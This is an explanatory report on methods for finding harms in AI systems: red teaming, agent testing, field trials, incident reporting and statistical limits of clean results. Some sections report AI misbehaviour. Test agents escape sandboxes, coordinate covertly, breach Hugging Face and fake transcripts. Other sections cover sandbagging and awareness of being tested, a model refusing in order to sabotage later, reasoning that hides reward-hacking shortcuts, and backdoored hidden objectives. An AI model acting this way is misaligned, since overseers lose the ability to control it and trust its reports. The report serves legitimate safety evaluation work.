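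Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. According to ITPro Today, 76% of submissions on faulty mathematics succeeded, compared with 45% of those on legal misinformation and 20% of those that tried to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. One well-known trick failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question based on a false assumption worked much better. When someone asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, a chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves. An ordinary user could trigger the same failure by accident. For example, an applicant who wrongly thinks a job requires a degree might ask how to make up for not having one, and the chatbot might confirm the mistake.

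These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models fail, since people presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked. The organisers also had trouble comparing the eight models, because the data did not identify the vendors and some systems had extra safety layers while others had little safety training.

The 2024 exercise required stronger evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers published a document stating what the system was supposed to do, and participants had to show that it did otherwise. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400. Most reports failed the first review, often because they gave only one example of a known kind of failure. The judges then began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence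 of a systematic flaw. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to collect such evidence and earned $2,350.

The software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could make the model look worse by hiding failed attempts. The judges still had difficulty deciding what was harmful, because some replies were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some depicted things that are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

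Recruiting the public can also identify skilled testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US pilot that enrolled 457 people to test a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and TV guide. The organisers drew the team for a later exercise on office software from the 30 highest scorers.

### Red teaming by other models

Automated red teaming typically uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge model, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). In a common version, the attacker writes a prompt, the judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker uses the score to revise its prompt. This can produce thousands of attacks without thousands of hours of human work. The resulting attack success rate is specific to the attacker used, its instructions and the number of revisions it was allowed.

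Red-teaming instructions affect the results more than a reader of the final percentage might expect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to target three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacker, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. It made 22,500 attacks on five target models, and 20,812 of those attacks produced usable results.

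| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad kind of harm / narrower kind / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because they wrote different instructions. For example, GLM-5.2, one of the stronger models, gave harmful replies to 13.9% of attacks when the instructions named physical harm in general, but to 5.3% when they named one especially dangerous example.

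The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker because they came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. Each kind of harm had only one specific example, so the study can't fully separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the example chosen. The main patterns still appeared when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and as a target.

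Another weakness of automation, Park and colleagues point out, is that an attacking model may have the same blind spots as its target. If neither model treats bad advice about parental leave as a harm, thousands of attacks could miss it.

### Agents in simulated workplaces

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. An agent version of the screening tool might read CVs, write to applicants and book interviews, so the evaluator has to judge its actions as well as its words. Evaluators usually build a mock workplace, which here would have a fake mailbox, a calendar and a database of invented applicants. The evaluator gives the agent an ordinary task and adds a complication, such as a CV containing hidden instructions, then checks which emails it sent and who got an interview.

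In a simulated workplace, checking the mailbox to see what an agent sent can be easier than deciding whether a paragraph is demeaning. But evaluators have to build the workplace, and each run may take minutes or hours. Repeating a scenario shows how often the agent behaves a certain way in that scenario. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the workplace is fake.

Evaluators can invite the public to attack agents too. For a month in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan ran a challenge covering 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, a success rate of about 3.4%. The prizes came to $171,800, less than $3 per success. The results show that agents could fail in many ways, but not that 3.4% of ordinary tasks would go wrong, because the participants were trying to cause failures and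 could learn from each attempt. The success rate also depends on the testers' tools. When Park and colleagues had 71 people test shopping agents, the average success rate was 4.0% without AI help and 14.2% with it.

### Reassurance without information

A vendor that says "we red-teamed the chatbot and fixed the problems" has told applicants almost nothing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) asks whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater" and points out that the term's meaning and its possible role in regulation are unclear. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) adds that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook the people and procedures around it. For example, the vendor's testers could try to make the chatbot insult them without learning that recruiters receive a transcript of every conversation, including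 the questions about disability.

Newer protocols address part of this criticism by fixing the scope, sampling and reporting in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, and the conditions of the attack. Evaluators should also check that the requests are harmful and report the judge's errors for each system. Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. They want evaluators to disclose the instructions, or at least their main features if the full text could help attackers.

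A useful report on the chatbot might describe two stages of testing. In the first, two employment lawyers and four former applicants look for what can go wrong. Each spends three hours seeking advice that could cause someone to lose a job, and they find that the chatbot misstates the rules on old convictions. In the second, the vendor estimates how often the chatbot gives harmful advice by sampling 400 of last month's questions and asking each five times. Two raters find harmful advice in 36 of the 2,000 replies (1.8%), all from 11 questions. The report would also list what nobody tested, such as questions in other languages.

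Such a protocol can't make a company choose an awkward question or publish a bad answer. Strict sampling can also stop testers from pursuing something unexpected, so it makes sense to let them explore first.

### Harm caused by the evaluation itself

Tests can hurt people. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, suggest choosing the evaluation with the highest expected value, where

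value = information gained − ethical harm − cost

Tesla's testing of automated driving on public roads in California drew criticism over crashes. Road tests can reveal problems that a simulator misses, but other drivers have not agreed to take part. The formula can't settle such cases on its own, because the team has to predict all three quantities and decide how much weight to give to privacy, fairness and other values. The total can also be low even when a few people are seriously harmed.

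Testers are the first people at risk, because they may have to read disturbing material and sometimes invent it. Automation reduces this work but does not eliminate it. Feffer and colleagues still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output of their automated attacks. Sensible precautions include warning testers beforehand, letting them decline topics, limiting their time on the worst material and offering support afterwards.

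Evaluations also use information about people who may not know it is being used. The 400 questions in the chatbot example came from real applicants, some of whom will have mentioned illnesses or convictions. The vendor could remove identifying details, but an unusual history can still identify someone. To test for data leaks, the vendor can plant invented secrets instead of using real information, as the organisers did in Singapore.

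A test can also harm people outside it. If the screening agent had access to a live mailbox during a test, it could send rejections to real applicants. Publishing successful attacks might help others repeat them, so Feffer and colleagues share their full collection only with researchers and the affected developers' safety teams, and only on request.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company ran its models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do. The agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they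 also got into systems used by customers of other companies.

The evaluation organisation METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had quickly found a way to generate the hidden strings without solving them. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version did not check their method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

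The impossible tasks were therefore a safety problem as well as a measurement problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Evaluators should check whether a task can be solved, and give agents an acceptable way to stop and report that it can't. Isolation also has to cover shared services. These agents had separate environments but used the same service to install software, which they turned into a message board and a route to the internet.

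Someone also has to watch the test and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May. After another alert on June 27, on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, about a week after the attack ended. The company had tools for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, although it made that estimate after studying the incident. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

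Logs also need protection, because METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small, but more careful fakes would have been harder to detect. The percentage is approximate because METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An employer testing a screening agent can apply the same precautions on a smaller scale by using a mail server that can't reach real applicants, storing the logs where the agent can't edit them, and naming a person who can switch it off.

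## Finding harms once the system is in use

Tests before launch depend on guesses about how people will behave. After a CV-screening tool has led to a few good hires, a recruiter may stop questioning its scores, and applicants may learn to write CVs that score well. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may answer the same question differently for two applicants. Some harms also build up over time. An applicant who gets slightly discouraging advice every week might eventually stop applying, though no single reply would look harmful to a tester.

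### A field trial in child protection

A randomised field trial is the most direct way to measure a system's effects. Grimon and Mills ran one on an algorithm for child protection, where a missed case and a needless investigation can both do serious harm.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studies a tool used in a large Colorado county, where social workers investigate about 30% of the reports they review. The tool, which is related to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use any information about the new allegation. Teams of about five workers heard the allegation, looked up the score and decided together whether to investigate, and they were free to ignore the score.

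The researchers randomised access to the score by household. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams could see scores for roughly half the households. A family kept its assignment if somebody reported it again, which prevented families with repeated reports from moving between groups. Teams wrote down at least 73% of the scores available to them, so the results measure the effect of offering the tool, whether or not a team used it.

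To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records, since the agency's records depend partly on whom people choose to report. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index", in which rare kinds of visit count as much as common ones.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
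|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60%. These results are moderately good evidence of a benefit. All six counts moved in the same direction, but no single change is significant at the 5% level. The researchers registered the six counts in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%.

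The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but chance could explain the narrowing. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error.

The tool also seems to have changed whom the agency investigated. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated when teams couldn't see the score, and about equally likely when they could. The change is large, but the trial included only 170 Black children, split into four groups by risk level and by whether teams could see the score.

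### What a test of the algorithm alone would have suggested

An evaluator testing this algorithm before launch would probably have compared its scores with what later happened to children. The algorithm would have done fairly well, since it ranks a child the agency later removed above one the agency did not remove about 76% of the time. The evaluator might then have expected the algorithm to help by sending investigators to children with high scores.

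In fact, the workers carried out about as many investigations as before, and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. But they got better in other ways at choosing which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when workers didn't have the tool, and about 11% when they did. With the tool, teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that summarising the family's history let workers pay more attention to the new allegation.

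The same test could have raised a false alarm about disparities. The researchers calculated that if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, Hispanic and low-income children would have faced significantly more investigations than they did under workers without the tool. This did not happen in the trial, because the workers did not follow the scores mechanically, but it might happen at an agency whose managers insisted that they do so.

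It is less clear whether the workers also protected children better than the algorithm would have alone. State law ruled out an algorithm-only group, so the researchers had to estimate its results. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children it would have left out would have come to no extra harm. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the tool did slightly better than this best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the abstract, the researchers state more confidently that workers with the tool would outperform the algorithm alone.

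An employer could run a similar trial by showing recruiters the screening tool's scores for a random half of vacancies. The trial would need many vacancies and a measure of success that did not come from the tool. The employer would also have to choose carefully which outcomes to measure, because a trial can miss any harm that isn't measured. Hospital visits, for example, are a poor measure of the distress of a family under investigation.

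### Incident databases and logs

Few organisations will run a trial for every harm they have listed, and trials are a poor way to find unlisted ones. Incident databases cover a wider range of harms, but the public ones mostly collect news events about any AI system, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. One entry records that New Orleans police used banned facial recognition software. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often the software misidentifies people, because it describes a police decision. Even where the law requires companies to report serious incidents, an evaluator also needs to know how many people used the system without one.

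Developers can study ordinary use through their logs. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations with its Claude models and has Claude label each group. To protect privacy, the system shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations and leaves out very small groups. The groups can reveal unplanned uses, such as applicants asking a recruitment chatbot for legal advice. But leaving out small groups may hide a harm that affects only a few people. Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends, so a conversation may appear to have gone well even if the applicant later follows bad advice and loses a job.

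### Pooling individual reports

People affected by a system can see its effects, and they sometimes report them publicly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that it had become absurdly agreeable, validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's own checks had not identified the problem beforehand, and the company withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

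Dai and colleagues think the company was lucky that this fault was so easy to share. It affected almost everyone, and the examples were funny or alarming. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine and newspaper features but no comparable response from the company. The problem was probably harder to fix, but the researchers suspect that scattered personal stories were also weaker evidence of a pattern.

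Their alternative is aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular system report specific experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Existing complaint systems often don't pool reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards complaints to banks, which must respond, but it concentrates on resolving each one. Academics who analysed the complaints together found problematic trends. Mozilla asked volunteers to record YouTube videos they regretted watching and pooled the data. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed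 whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

The statistics come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). Their tests compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system, and flag any group that is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. An administrator who ran an ordinary significance test after every new report would eventually get a false alarm, so the researchers use tests that allow for continuous checking.

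In one version, an imaginary gambler for each group starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the group will turn up in the reports more often than the chosen factor allows. The test flags the group if the gambler reaches $290. If the group is not over-represented to that degree, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of ever flagging any group wrongly is therefore at most 29/290, or 10%.

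The researchers applied this to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database of voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. With the factor set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Studies confirming that young men were most at risk came later. However, the researchers already knew to search for myocarditis, which doctors' case reports had first brought to attention in 2021. The method also finds large groups sooner than small ones harmed to the same degree.

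### When groups report at different rates

Suppose 12,000 applicants use the recruitment chatbot, and 60 of them complain that its advice cost them an interview. The complaint rate is 0.4% in group A and 1% in group B. If group B's users are three times as likely to report the same harm, perhaps because a community organisation has told them how, then the harm is more common in group A, despite its lower complaint rate.

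| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints | 40 | 20 |
| Complaints per user | 0.4% | 1% |
| Share of harmed users who complain (assumed) | 10% | 30% |
| Harmed users | 400 | about 67 |
| Rate of harm | 4% | 3.3% |

Group A is now worse off. The order reverses whenever group B's users are more than 2.5 times as likely to report as group A's, because 2.5 is the ratio of the two complaint rates.

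Group B makes up 17% of users but 33% of complaints, about twice its share, and chance alone would rarely produce that gap. Collecting more complaints would not help, because a larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Dai and colleagues handle this with a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. A group's risk relative to the average is

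relative risk = over-representation in reports / relative report-to-incidence ratio

In the example, the ratio is 0.30 for group B and 60/467 = 0.129 for all users, so group B's ratio is 2.33 times the average. Group B's relative risk is 2/2.33 = 0.86, which means its users suffer the harm 14% less often than the average user.

An evaluator can't calculate these ratios from complaints alone, but may be able to set a limit on them. If no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 must suffer at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm. The vendor could check this limit by surveying a random sample of users from each group, including those who never complained. The survey would also help with the opposite error, in which people suffer a great deal of harm without triggering an alarm because they distrust the company or don't know that a complaint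 form exists.

### What users notice

Users sometimes test a system for bias themselves. In September 2020, people on Twitter began testing the algorithm that chose which part of a tall image to preview. They ran paired tests, posting images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapping the positions. The preview often showed the white face either way. Twitter had checked the algorithm for bias before launch and reported finding none. Its follow-up analysis in 2021 found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women. The bias was smaller than the viral examples suggested, as one would expect when people share the most striking cases. Twitter moved to showing images uncropped.

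In a participatory audit, researchers organise this kind of scrutiny and let the people affected decide what counts as a problem. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) describes three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine for Wikipedia. One version matched keywords and the other used a neural model to judge meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the neural version scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of how well relevant results are ranked, while the keyword version scored 0.09. Participants also preferred the neural results, but one note read, "All dead? All men?" They wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a bad result. One participant described the filters on offer as tape over a problem that had occurred much earlier.

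The relevance score could not have revealed the lack of diversity, though experts have other measures that might. Participants also had a hint, since the facilitators had earlier shown them a search for "chemist" with a similar lack of diversity.

Participants were much worse at spotting sabotage. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to a biography of a woman named Helen Keaney, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller. Participants had come to trust the neural version by then, and they accepted the ranking until the facilitators had repeatedly prompted them to look more closely. Worked examples of manipulation might have helped, but an audit that relies on users' suspicions will tend to miss faults in a system that usually seems competent.

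Local knowledge made more difference in Hawaii, where public schools must teach Hawaiian culture and language. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops with 22 educators for *Whose Knowledge Counts?*. Half of the educators had encountered biased output when using AI for teaching. One had asked ChatGPT to organise the year's traditional stories and noticed that it had confused two tales about Maui, one about finding the islands and the other about capturing the sun. Others had noticed phrases that no native speaker would put in a letter. Someone without that knowledge could easily have accepted all of this as fluent and plausible.

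The researchers also showed the educators a maths puzzle that a chatbot had written for ten-year-olds in Honolulu, about friends picking pineapples. The answer requires one child to pick 4.8 pineapples, a fault that an ordinary accuracy check would have found. Such a check would have missed the teachers' concern that the fruit is associated with plantations and colonisation. One response was, in essence, "They don't represent us at all", and participants suggested taro instead. Some wanted auditing tools to trace a source's genealogy, meaning who had passed the knowledge on, as Hawaiian tradition does. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should help decide who audits a system and what the audit is for. The study had 22 volunteers from two schools, so it can't show how common these errors are or whether other Hawaiian teachers would object to the same things.

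### Auditing each interaction

Personalisation makes it harder still to say what a system does, because the system may behave differently for each user. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that audits of such systems should take place within users' interactions with them. The argument concerns harms that people can recognise and report, such as feeling stereotyped, but does not cover slurs and other content that almost everyone would call harmful.

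Cha objects to three common assumptions among auditors. They often assume they can define a harm without observing real use, so they test a model that has no memory of the user. They treat a demographic group as though its members would all object to the same replies. And they test once, although both the system and the user may change. For example, someone might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their own culture, but find them reductive after the tenth.

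Cha argues that having a system learn what each user dislikes would burden some people much more than others. Users whose views match the system's defaults would rarely need to correct it, while others would repeatedly get bad replies and have to explain what was wrong with them, with no assurance that explaining would help. They would also have to give up more privacy. An applicant whose chatbot keeps recommending jobs she can't physically do might have to tell the vendor about her disability to make it stop. Even if she only rejected the suggestions, the system might infer her disability from the pattern.

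Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful when the harm happens, with an optional explanation. The mark would affect later replies. To spread the work, users could also browse descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences, and adopt, edit or reject them. Users would not have to do any of this to be safe.

This is a position paper, and Cha has not tested the design. The design would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it, because a record of what someone finds hurtful is sensitive even without explanations, and the company running the system would normally hold it. Cha would prefer communities to govern such systems themselves. The design also depends on users recognising harm as it happens. The people who developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT might have marked nothing, and often those close to them raised the alarm. For harms like that, Dai and colleagues'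 suggestion of accepting reports from users' friends and families may work better, although someone else would then be disclosing the user's private life.

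## What a clean result does and does not show

Evaluations often find nothing wrong. The vendor of the recruitment chatbot might ask it 3,000 questions and find no harmful advice in the replies. That is good news, but the chatbot may still sometimes give harmful advice, and a short calculation shows how often it might.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

If the chatbot gives harmful advice with probability p, the chance that n independent replies are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run:

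(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives no harmful advice in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the chatbot answers a million questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 pieces of harmful advice a day.

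| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not a 95% probability that the rate is under 0.1%. The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero.

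The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the raters notice every failure. If the vendor produced its 3,000 questions by rewording 30 originals, and the chatbot responds the same way to every version of a question, the vendor has effectively run only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. If the raters miss half of the harmful replies, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

### When the tests differ from real use

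The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. In real use, 2% of questions might come from applicants with old convictions, whom the chatbot misadvises 20% of the time. The overall failure rate would then be 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%, four times the bound. If none of the test questions mentioned a conviction, all 3,000 replies could still be harmless. Another 27,000 questions from the same source would lower the bound to 0.01% without revealing the fault.

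A random sample of 3,000 real questions would almost certainly have caught a failure that occurs in 0.4% of them, since the chance of a clean run would be about 6 in a million. But random sampling protects small groups less. If 1% of applicants write in Khmer, the sample contains about 30 of their questions, and a clean result puts an upper bound of only about 10% on their failure rate. Detecting a gap between groups requires a large sample from each group for much the same reason.

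*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit with unrepresentative queries can overestimate or underestimate a disparity. It proposes that several auditors pool their results to cover more kinds of queries and share the cost. With pooling, however, a participant secretly working with the model's provider could submit false figures that make the model look fair, so the method has to withstand some dishonest participants.

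A model that refuses every request on a test list may still comply if the same requests are worded slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training.

### How results age

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether results last that long by running one fairness audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to language models. In each call, a model read a start-up pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, which suggested their gender and origin, and in university, which was either elite (such as Harvard) or less prestigious (such as Utah).

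Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed. The premium for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and a premium of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared.

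The prompts were identical, and a third run five weeks later gave an elite premium of 0.38, so random variation between runs probably does not explain the whole change. The evidence is stronger for a shift in the overall pattern (p = 0.005) than for a change in any one bias. In the stricter analysis, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls, no single change was significant after correction for multiple testing. Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

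Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 runs, which covered models from five providers, but the form of the bias could change when a provider replaced a model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and offered about €30,000 more to those it funded. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but offered only about €9,000 more. An auditor relying on the 2025 results would have focused on the amounts offered and missed most of the bias in the new model.

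Customers may get little warning of such changes. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months before retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, providers with a six-month policy gave three months' notice. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor under the old name. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and having providers record the exact version with every reply.

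Performance can also shift within weeks. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings on four dates about two weeks apart, and its accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87%. An employer could check for such shifts cheaply by running the same few hundred CVs through its screening tool every week and repeating the full audit if the scores change.

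### Models that recognise tests

Even a recent test on realistic inputs can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a low score may lead the developer to release a model with too few safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some frontier systems can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

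Developers have started to examine this themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI lab as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. The researchers also looked for signs that the models could tell the simulation from real work. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being in a test than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That makes its clean result somewhat more credible, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

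One way to measure the problem is to present the same task twice, once in a form that the model recognises as a test and once in a form that resembles ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that, if the two results differ, evaluators limit any safety claim to the conditions they examined. The second version is hard to make convincing. For the screening agent, a mailbox with only five messages, all from applicants whose names look invented, would probably not be realistic enough.

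A model's written reasoning can help evaluators interpret a clean result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained several models to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one test, a supposed employee pressed one of these models to release another AI system without authorisation. The model wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might give it more freedom to sabotage work later. It then refused, so an evaluator who checked only its actions would have recorded good behaviour.

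### Training that hides the evidence

A model's written reasoning is useful as evidence only if it continues to reflect what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes its tests but does not otherwise work.

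Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem was shrinking.

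In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, and other models may respond more or less strongly. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that when a monitor catches only some violations, training can favour breaking the rules if that still earns more reward on average than following them.

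If a vendor keeps adjusting its screening tool until it passes a name-swapping test, the tool may still penalise career breaks. The vendor could guard against this by having someone else hold back a second set of tests until the adjustments are finished.

### Planting a fault to test the auditors

Evaluators can test an evaluation method by planting a known fault in a system and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. For the screening tool, an employer could make a copy that deducts ten points for a career break, then hand it to auditors along with some unaltered copies. The employer could then see whether the auditors find the planted fault and whether they raise false alarms about the unaltered copies.

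The results help to interpret a clean audit. Consider an employer who thinks there is a 20% chance that its tool penalises career breaks. If the auditors find such faults 75% of the time and never raise false alarms, a clean audit reduces that chance to

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) = 5.9%

If they find such faults only 25% of the time, the chance after a clean audit is still 15.8%, so the employer has learned very little.

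*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes an exercise of this kind. One group trained a language model on invented documents about 52 errors made by reward models, the models that score replies during training. One supposed error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do what the documents said reward models favour.

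Four teams of auditors, who knew nothing about the fault, then investigated. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. They found the small part of the data that described the errors, some by examining the model's internal workings and some by getting it to reveal information. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not identify the objective.

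This fits the view that auditors need more than black-box access, but the exercise was small. By the same arithmetic as before, three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37% (0.05 to the power of 1/3). The teams also differed in size and experience, as well as in access. The training documents stated the errors outright, which probably made the fault easier to find than one that arose by accident.

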